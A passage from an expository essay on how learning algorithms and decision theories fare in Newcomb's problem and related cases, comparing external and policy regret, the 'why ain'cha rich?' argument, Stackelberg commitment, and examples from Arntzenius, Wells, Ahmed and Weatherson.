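If the predictor is perfect and all payoffs are divided by $1,001,000 to fit the scale, one-boxing always earns about 0.999 and two-boxing about 0.001. One hypothesis always recommends one-boxing and promises 0.999. Whenever the agent tests this hypothesis, the agent receives the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record never falls. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and after some point must always estimate at least 0.999. Because the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must also reach 0.999, which is possible only if it one-boxes in almost every round.

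This is an instance of a general theorem. If some option guarantees at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, and the agent can efficiently identify that option and compute the guarantee, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least as high as the guarantee.

The dominance argument has no effect on these agents. A hypothesis might recommend two-boxing and promise the full reward of 1, on the grounds that the box would have been full for a one-boxer. It would lose nearly its entire bid each time it won the auction. If it is first on the list, then after each loss it cannot outbid the one-boxing hypothesis again until the total number of rounds has grown about 2.7-fold.

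The predictor does not have to be perfect. At 90 percent accuracy, one-boxing averages $900,000, though no single round is guaranteed to pay anything. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for options with random rewards, using hypotheses whose promised reward is slightly below the true average. Against a predictor that tracks its choices, the agent must therefore average at least $900,000, and two-boxing would pull it below that because it averages only $101,000.

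How an agent fares against a strategy-reading predictor depends on how it runs its tests. The auction is deterministic, so the predictor can foresee the tests and fill the box for each round of one-boxing. If an agent two-boxed most of the time and chose its rare tests at random, the box would usually be empty when it one-boxed. The tests would then discredit the one-boxing hypothesis, and the agent could go on two-boxing. The self-driving car faced the same difficulty, since its random trials did not reveal how other drivers would respond to a settled policy.

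The criterion uses only the agent's choices and estimates, the rewards it receives, and the hypotheses' recommendations and promises. It needs no payoffs for untaken options, so it also gives a clear answer in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, where it requires the agent to take the guaranteed 1/2 in almost every round.

Comparisons with untaken options cause trouble for other kinds of agents too. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by searching for proofs about its own program. If it searches long enough, it can prove that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. An agent that satisfies Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion cannot make this mistake indefinitely,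 because it must test the hypothesis that promises $10.

A simpler rule would be to follow whichever hypothesis has been associated with the highest rewards, as in the law of effect. Oesterheld and colleagues explain why this can fail. Suppose an agent must pick a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One policy picks the largest number. The other picks the smallest number above 1/2, if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tries the first policy mainly on lists with no numbers above 1/2, and the second mainly on lists that have them, the second will appear better even though it is worse. The criterion avoids this problem by comparing the rewards from following each hypothesis with the rewards that hypothesis promised, which can change from round to round.

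The criterion does not guarantee how soon an agent will one-box, and it permits many outcomes in games. Two agents that satisfy it can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each considers only the current round's reward, whereas two learners that eliminate external regret end up defecting. But two agents that satisfy the criterion can also settle very close to mutual defection, so it does not ensure that agents who could do well together will do so.

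### An agent that plans with its own probabilities

Aryal and colleagues test a different kind of agent on Newcomb's problem, one based on infra-Bayesianism. The agent considers a set of possible models of its environment and judges each policy by its expected reward under the model where that policy does worst. A related series of articles, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, covers repeated versions of the problem within learning theory.

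In the experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy setting is α, the predictor fills the box with probability

(2α − 1) × p + (1 − α).

At α = 1 this equals p, and at α = 0.5 it is one half whatever the agent does. The agent's expected reward is

11 − 10α + (20α − 11) × p,

which rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls with p if α is below 0.55.

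The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, α, so it calculates the expected reward for a range of action probabilities p and chooses the best. It one-boxed when α was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the optimum. When the predictor has a perfect copy of the agent's probability, a one-boxer gets $10 per episode and a two-boxer gets $1.

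Aryal and colleagues conclude that their agent outperforms classical decision theories. However, they ran no CDT or EDT agents in the Newcomb experiment and only describe what such agents would do. Their agent also learned nothing, as they acknowledge, because it knew the rules from the start. With no uncertainty about the rules, considering the worst possible model made no difference, so any agent that maximised expected reward over p would have made the same choices.

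The comparison with CDT also depends on giving the two agents different options. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses p, and a CDT agent that could choose p would make the same choice. The CDT agent in the comparison two-boxes because it can choose only an act.

Aryal and colleagues define regret as how much less an agent earns than the optimal policy would. This is a form of policy regret. Against a perfect predictor, their agent has no regret and a two-boxer has a regret of $9 per episode. External regret holds the contents of the box fixed, and by that measure their agent has a regret of $1 per episode and the two-boxer has none.

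### Evidence or arithmetic

Someone who accepts two-boxing can predict every result in this section as accurately as someone who rejects it. Both would expect Exp3 to one-box against an accurate choice-tracking predictor and to average more than multiplicative weights. They disagree about which comparison should guide a choice, and each algorithm has one built in. Multiplicative weights compares the payoffs of both options from the same boxes, while Exp3 compares payoffs from different rounds, when the boxes may have held different amounts. Oesterheld notes that decision theories may be untestable because nobody can observe what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

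Some researchers nevertheless think learning should shape decision theory. In a discussion of Finnveden (2019), *Formalising decision theory is hard*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that a realistic agent must learn everything it knows, including how the predictor behaves. In repeated play, Kosoy expects any reinforcement learning algorithm to converge to one-boxing, because it comes to believe that taking one box *causes* the money to appear. Kosoy later qualifies this, saying a learner would converge to two-boxing against a predictor that analyses the learner's source code and ignores its choices, which is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorem.

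A two-boxer can reply that the learner's belief is false, since the predictor fills the box before the learner acts. But it is hard to say what evidence should have led the learner to that conclusion. Randomising a choice, the usual way to find out what it causes, does not help against a choice-tracking predictor, which foresees even the random draw. A learner that sees only its choices and payoffs cannot distinguish this predictor from a machine that fills the box after the choice. To make this reply, the two-boxer must know when the predictor acted, and a learner without that knowledge has not misused its evidence.

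In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019), an overseer rewards an artificial agent according to how much money the overseer thinks it has made. If the overseer sees the money, the reward depends on the contents of the boxes, and the agent's decision theory determines whether it one-boxes. If the overseer sees only the choice, it must estimate the money, and the overseer's method of estimation determines what the agent does. With a 90 percent accurate predictor, the best estimate is $900,000 after one-boxing and $101,000 after two-boxing. The reward depends causally on the choice, so an agent that follows CDT will one-box to get the larger reward.

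An overseer that accepts CDT agrees that these are the best estimates of what the agent has earned, but doesn't want the agent to choose by them. It can instead calculate the rewards for both choices using the same probability that the box is full. If that probability is one half, it pays $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, and the agent two-boxes. The overseer then knowingly gives inaccurate rewards. A comment on *Language models can be utility maximising agents* applies the same idea to systems that learn to predict utility from observed actions and then choose the action with the highest prediction. Such a system seems to follow EDT, even if nobody intended it to.

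Under Bell and colleagues' theorem, learners that converge and keep exploring end up two-boxing. This shows a difference between evaluating acts and evaluating policies, and doesn't favour CDT over EDT. Against a strategy-reading predictor, EDT also recommends two-boxing to an agent that knows its own probabilities and chooses only an act, because the act gives it no further evidence about the box. Neal points out that CDT and EDT diverge only if the chooser has time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes, since earlier deliberation might influence the prediction. A learning algorithm does much of its deliberating in earlier rounds, and a strategy-reading predictor bases its prediction on the result.

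Kosoy and Abram Demski, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, disagree about a learner whose meetings with the predictor are so far apart that it cares little about the next one. The predictor learns from the learner's past choices, but the learner prefers an extra $1,000 now to a full box much later. Kosoy thinks the learner should two-box because its preferences favour doing so. Demski replies that the learner can imagine having been a one-boxer and regret that it was not. If the predictor could forecast well from the first round, a one-boxer would be better off immediately, so impatience would not justify two-boxing. Demski thinks a proper definition of this regret "would allow a learner to one-box".

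## Whether learners without regret count as rich

A two-boxing learner that meets an accurate predictor has no external regret and earns about $1,000 a round. One-boxers earn about $1,000,000. Defenders of one-boxing take this as a sign that two-boxers choose badly, and ask them "why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, state the argument in steps, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, repeats roughly as follows:

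1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers earn more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse.

If the argument that it is rational to one-box is sound, it also counts against learners that eliminate external regret, since they too end up two-boxing.

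### The reply that there was no million to take

The conclusion follows from the premises only if earning more is somehow linked to choosing well. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that the link cannot be that rational people maximise expected return given the act, because that is EDT. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which one-boxers' rationality best explains why they are richer.

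Causal decision theorists explain the one-boxers' wealth differently. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replies that when two-boxers chose, "there were no millions to be had". They chose between $1,000 and nothing, while one-boxers chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Lewis quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper's conclusion that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since their irrationality does not cause the reward.

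Wells supports the reply with a case in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Each month a blue-eyed person one-boxes and makes $1,000,000, and a green-eyed person two-boxes and makes $1,000. Nobody would infer that one-boxing is wise, since the blue-eyed person could have made $1,001,000 by two-boxing. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have whatever neural property the scan detects.

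The strength of the analogy depends on the predictor. In the eye-colour case, the blue-eyed person loses $1,000 a month by both external and policy regret, because the observer would have filled the box for a blue-eyed two-boxer too. The two measures would also give the same result for a predictor that detects a fixed trait. But if the predictor reads the learner's current strategy, a different strategy would have changed what was in the box, which is impossible in the eye-colour case.

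Lewis did not think his reply should persuade one-boxers. He asked whether a predictor could do to followers of EDT what Newcomb's predictor does to followers of CDT, by leaving the million only for people who make the choice that EDT condemns. No such predictor is possible. If EDT condemned one-boxing, the predictor's policy would make one-boxing strong evidence of a full box, and EDT would then recommend it. Likewise, if EDT condemned two-boxing, the policy would lead EDT to recommend two-boxing. If EDT rated the two choices equally, the predictor would never leave a million, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000. So followers of EDT never expect to be richly rewarded for a choice they consider irrational, and they can consistently keep treating riches as a sign of rationality. Lewis regretfully called the result a "standoff".

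Ahmed objects to the reply on different grounds, using Frankfurt cases, which are thought experiments about moral responsibility. In these cases, someone does something willingly, but a hidden onlooker who can foresee their decisions would have made them do it if they had been going to decide otherwise. Many philosophers say that this person had no opportunity to act differently. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who says so cannot also excuse two-boxers by saying they never had an opportunity to make more money. Ahmed says that two-boxers who want to keep this excuse must accept that certain opportunities do exist in Frankfurt cases.

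### Three senses of "rich"

Much of the dispute depends on what "rich" means. It might mean having the highest income, having taken the most money available given how the boxes were filled, or having the highest income among agents with equal opportunities.

The one-boxer earns $999,000 more per round than the two-boxer. External regret favors the two-boxer, because it compares what a learner took with what it could have taken from the same boxes. But a learner can take everything in the boxes and still earn very little. The two-boxer gets only $1,000 a round, which is the least that two-boxing can pay, even against an opponent trying to minimize the learner's income.

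Equal opportunities are harder to apply. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers each meet a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time:

| Opaque box | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 900 people, $1,000,000 each | 100 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Empty | 100 people, $0 each | 900 people, $1,000 each |
| Average over everyone | $900,000 | $101,000 |

If people have equal opportunities only when their boxes hold the same amounts, the fair comparison is within a row, and two-boxers are $1,000 richer in both rows. If facing the same predictor with the same rule is enough, the fair comparison is between the averages, and one-boxers are $799,000 richer.

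Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, argues that comparing agents' incomes is relevant only when they face the same choice. Everyone who flies first class is rich, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. He counts two choices as the same if all the relevant facts outside the agents' control, including what is in the box, are the same. Ahmed groups agents by the information they have when they choose. Under functional decision theory, an agent considers what would happen if the theory recommended each act. Its supporters group together even agents who can see different amounts in their boxes. Schwarz admits that he cannot justify his grouping without begging the question, and thinks the same is true of the others.

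Two-boxers and followers of EDT will disagree about how to apply the standard that a comparison is fair if the agents' circumstances differ only in their choices and in whatever those choices make a difference to. A two-boxer will take "make a difference to" to mean "cause", which rules out the comparison between averages, while a follower of EDT will take it to mean "give evidence of", which allows it. So the standard isn't neutral, because we have to assume one of the two theories before we can use it to judge the comparison.

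In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer proposes that the mark of rationality is creating wealth in the long run rather than having it. The million was in the one-boxer's box before the choice, so a causal decision theorist will not say that the choice created it. A follower of EDT has no more reason to accept this test than to accept Lewis's reply.

### What a credible commitment would earn

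Game theory gives another way to judge whether $1,000 a round is a good income. Suppose the predictor is a player who scores 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. In each cell, the learner's payoff comes first:

| Learner's choice | Predictor leaves the box empty | Predictor fills the box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $0, 0 | $1,000,000, 1 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000, 1 | $1,001,000, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two-boxing is better for the learner in both columns, and the predictor's best response is to leave the box empty, so the only Nash equilibrium pays the learner $1,000.

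The learner does far better if it can credibly commit to a strategy before the predictor moves. The most a player can earn this way is its Stackelberg value, which *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) defines assuming that the other player breaks ties in the committed player's favour. If the learner commits to one-boxing every time, the predictor fills the box and the learner earns $1,000,000. If it commits to one-boxing with probability one half, the predictor scores equally well whether or not it fills the box. Under the tie-breaking assumption the predictor fills it, so the learner earns $1,000,500 on average, which is its Stackelberg value.

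Learners without regret often fall short of this benchmark. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, consider two players who each choose a learning algorithm for a long repeated game. They show that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one player would earn substantially more per round by switching from a no-swap-regret algorithm to its Stackelberg strategy. Newcomb's game has a pure Nash equilibrium, but the learner would still gain by switching. For neither player to gain by switching, some correlated equilibrium must give each of them its Stackelberg value. The only correlated equilibrium in Newcomb's game is two-boxing with an empty box, which gives the learner $999,500 less than its Stackelberg value.

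Eliminating more regret can even reduce a player's income. Brown and colleagues give a game in which a player earns 0 if both the player and the opponent eliminate swap regret. If the player eliminates only external regret, the player earns at least 0 in the long run and can earn as much as 1 per round.

If the predictor is itself a learning algorithm, the chooser can get its Stackelberg value without announcing a strategy. Suppose the chooser one-boxes for the first half of a long series and two-boxes for the second half. A predictor that runs multiplicative weights soon learns to fill the box and keeps filling it until close to the end, because one-boxing is still the more frequent choice in its record. The chooser averages about $1,000,500 a round, with an external regret of $500 a round. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that nobody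 can do noticeably better than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with only two options and no external regret, such as this predictor.

In larger games, a player who does not know how its opponent will respond must find its Stackelberg strategy by experiment. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the number of rounds this takes grows only polynomially against opponents without swap regret. In certain games it grows exponentially against some opponents that guarantee only low external regret.

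A two-boxer can accept all these figures, since causal decision theorists also favour committing to one-boxing before the prediction. The Stackelberg value measures what the learner loses by being unable or failing to commit. A two-boxer will deny that it measures any mistake made after the predictor has acted. *On Functional Decision Theory* allows that an engineer might reasonably build whichever agent would earn the most over its lifetime. But which agent that is depends on the environment, since someone might equally well offer good options to CDT agents and bad ones to everyone else.

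### Betting after an announcement

Arntzenius tries to turn the argument around with a case in which followers of EDT are the poorer ones. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 percent of a long series of games. Before each game, Mary must take one of two bets:

| Bet | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| On the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

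Just before Mary bets, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the games tells her whether she will win or lose. If she is told she will win, the Yankees bet is sure to pay $1 and the Red Sox bet $2. If she is told she will lose, the Yankees bet is sure to cost $2 and the Red Sox bet $1. EDT recommends the Red Sox in both cases, so Mary always bets on them and loses an average of 70 cents per bet. Someone who follows CDT and stays 90 percent confident in the Yankees bets on them every time and gains an average of 70 cents per bet.

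A learner ends up in Mary's position if it keeps separate records for the two announcements and learns from the payoffs it receives. After "you will win", the Red Sox bet pays $1 more than the Yankees bet, and after "you will lose", it loses $1 less. The learner therefore settles on the Red Sox bet, which loses an average of $0.70 a game. If it ignored the announcements, it would bet on the Yankees and gain an average of $0.70, so using the announcements costs it an average of $1.40 a game.

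External regret detects the mistake of always betting on the Red Sox. This bettor loses an average of 70 cents a game. With the results of the games held fixed, always betting on the Yankees would have earned 70 cents a game, so the regret is $1.40 a game. Policy regret against a constant bet is the same, because betting on the Yankees would have changed the predictor's announcements but not the results of the games.

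The regret disappears if one holds the announcements fixed instead. A Red Sox bettor hears "you will lose" before 90 percent of games. If those announcements had still been true of a bet on the Yankees, that bet would have averaged

0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × (−$2) = −$1.70,

which is $1 worse than betting on the Red Sox. The title of one essay on the problem, *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds*, states the obvious objection to this calculation: the predictor spoke about the bet that the person went on to place, not about the other one.

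One of Ahmed and Price's two objections to Arntzenius's example is that it is subtly incoherent. They draw on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when a belief in backward causation makes sense. The set-up can fail, for instance, when a learner reacts to the announcements. Suppose it bets on the Yankees after "you will lose" and on the Red Sox after "you will win". Whenever the Yankees are going to win, either announcement would lead it to place a bet that makes the announcement false. The predictor can always be right only about someone whose bet does not depend on the announcement.

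CDT also has a problem here. Wells shows that after the announcement "you will lose", CDT favours the Yankees only if the chance that they win is above two thirds. But a self-aware follower of CDT who believes the announcement and expects to bet on the Yankees must expect them to lose. Arntzenius avoids this problem by assuming, in a footnote, that the agent has no beliefs about which bet they will place.

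Ahmed and Price also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. In 100 games the two steady bettors do as follows:

| Announcement | Yankees bettor | Red Sox bettor |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | 90 games, +$1 each | 10 games, +$2 each |
| "You will lose" | 10 games, −$2 each | 90 games, −$1 each |
| Average over all games | +$0.70 | −$0.70 |

Among bettors who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do better. Wells agrees that this defeats the argument. EDT favours the Yankees before the announcement and the Red Sox after it, when Mary can correctly expect the Red Sox bet to do better given what she has heard, so EDT never recommends a bet that she would expect to do worse.

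However, in this table, as in the one for Newcomb's problem, the option with the lower average pays more in every row. A defender of EDT compares averages in Newcomb's problem and rows in the baseball case, on the grounds that Mary knows which row she is in and Newcomb's chooser does not. Schwarz replies that judging decision rules by their expected payoff given the agent's information and act is just judging them by EDT. The objection protects EDT from Arntzenius's example, but it means the "why ain'cha rich?" argument no longer looks like a plain appeal to results.

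### Boxes seen before the choice

Arntzenius also uses a case in which people can see what is in both boxes. One box holds a dollar, and the predictor puts $10 in the other only for people who will refuse the dollar. Followers of both CDT and EDT see that the second box is empty and take the dollar. The people who refuse the dollar get $10. Arntzenius calls them insane, and thinks nobody would take their wealth as a sign that they are more rational.

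| Learner | Earns per round | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes | $1 | $0 | $9 |
| Refuses the dollar | $10 | $1 | $0 |

Unlike EDT, policy regret favours one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent, which Arntzenius calls insane. Anyone who adopts policy regret because it supports one-boxing in the original problem must either accept one-boxing here too or explain why seeing the boxes should matter. Some one-boxers accept it. Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in a recent undergraduate class followed EDT. Many argued that one should commit to one-boxing, and agreed after some discussion that their reasoning also applies to the transparent case. Functional decision theory also recommends one-boxing in that case.

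*On Functional Decision Theory* answers that the comparison depends on how one measures success. Two-boxers do better than one-boxers among people who see a million in the box, and also among people who see an empty box. One-boxers are richer only because they see full boxes more often.

Calculating policy regret also requires a rule for how the predictor treats learners whose choice depends on whether they see the opaque box full or empty. If a learner takes one box when the opaque box is full and both when it is empty, either forecast will come true, and if it does the reverse, either forecast will be false. The description of the predictor doesn't determine what these learners would earn, so policy regret against them is undefined without such a rule.

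In another of Wells's cases, which uses the original prizes, people may look inside the opaque box before choosing or pay a fee to choose without looking. A follower of EDT will one-box without looking and two-box after looking. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate, they will therefore pay up to $799,000, the difference between the average winnings from these two choices, to avoid free information. Wells does not use this case against EDT, because its followers still end up richer than followers of CDT as long as the fee is below that amount.

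### Opportunities set by a coin

Wells's main case removes the predictor's influence over the money. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. A person may take the box for free or buy it for $3,000 with no added benefit. Taking it for free gains $1,000 on average, and buying it loses $2,000. Nobody would object to calling people who take it for free richer and more rational.

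Wells then adds a light. After the coin lands, a predictor forecasts whether the person will buy the box. The light is on if the box contains the check and the forecast is "free", and off if the box contains the invoice and the forecast is "buy". In the other two cases, a second coin decides whether the light is on. The person may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

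If the predictor is perfect, a person who has seen the light can work out the following averages given each act:

| Light | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | +$3,000 | about +$2,667 |
| Off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, for example, buying is a sign that the forecast was "buy". With that forecast, the light would have been off if the box held the invoice, so the check must be inside. With either signal, EDT recommends paying for a box that the person could take for free. A follower of EDT who foresees this pays the $2,000 to avoid looking. A follower of CDT looks and takes the box for free whatever the light shows, because buying makes them $3,000 poorer in every case.

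| Plan | Check | Invoice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take it for free | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |
| Pay the fee, then take it for free | +$4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |
| Look, then buy | +$3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |

A fair coin gives everyone the same chance of the check, so Wells concludes that followers of CDT are richer here because they choose better. External and policy regret agree for a learner, because nothing it does affects the coin. Compared with looking and taking the box for free, paying the fee has a regret of $2,000 a month and buying one of $3,000. Yet a learner that keeps a separate record of payoffs for each state of the light will learn to buy, just as it would learn to bet on the Red Sox.

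A defender of EDT might say that its followers lose money only because they cannot bind themselves to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that followers of CDT cannot bind themselves either, so this cannot explain why CDT's followers do better. The defence does work for a learner that chooses and evaluates whole plans. Such a learner would find that looking and taking the box for free has the highest average payoff, and that one-boxing does in the original problem with a predictor that reads strategies.

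Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. He extracts four possible problems from the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though they typically have better opportunities. He also offers a case in which followers of CDT have equal opportunities and end up poorer. The main complaint, as Weatherson explains it, is that the two kinds of agent are in different positions when they decide whether to look, because each knows which theory they will use afterwards. Weatherson doubts that this is fair to Wells. In Newcomb's problem, too, the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one, so if such differences make a comparison of incomes unfair, they also undermine the original argument.

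If Ahmed is right, one cannot fairly compare the incomes of learners who have different expectations about their own later choices, as learners in repeated play usually do. If Wells is right, income is good evidence when the environment does not depend on the learner, but in that case external regret already gives the same ranking.

Weatherson also has a case of his own that does not depend on such expectations. A fair coin lands in front of a player, who then says "Up" or "Down" to a demon. The demon cannot see the coin but has foreseen the player's strategy, and tries to guess how the coin fell. The player's payoffs are:

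| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, a follower of EDT says "Down", which almost certainly pays 44, whereas a player known to say "Up" would expect only 34. But this strategy reveals how the coin landed, so the demon always guesses correctly and the player averages 42. A follower of Gallow's version of CDT says "Up" after either result, so the demon has to guess at random and the player averages 127.

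Weatherson thinks the case shows that followers of EDT cannot coherently rely on the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. He does not conclude that Gallow's theory is better, since it earns less than EDT in Newcomb's problem. The theories disagree only about what to say after tails, and the payoff of 400 is available only after heads. If that payoff were below 60, followers of EDT would be richer, though neither theory's advice after tails would change. Policy regret takes the 400 into account because it evaluates the player's whole strategy and lets the demon respond. A follower of EDT has a policy regret of 85 a game, but neither player has any external regret.
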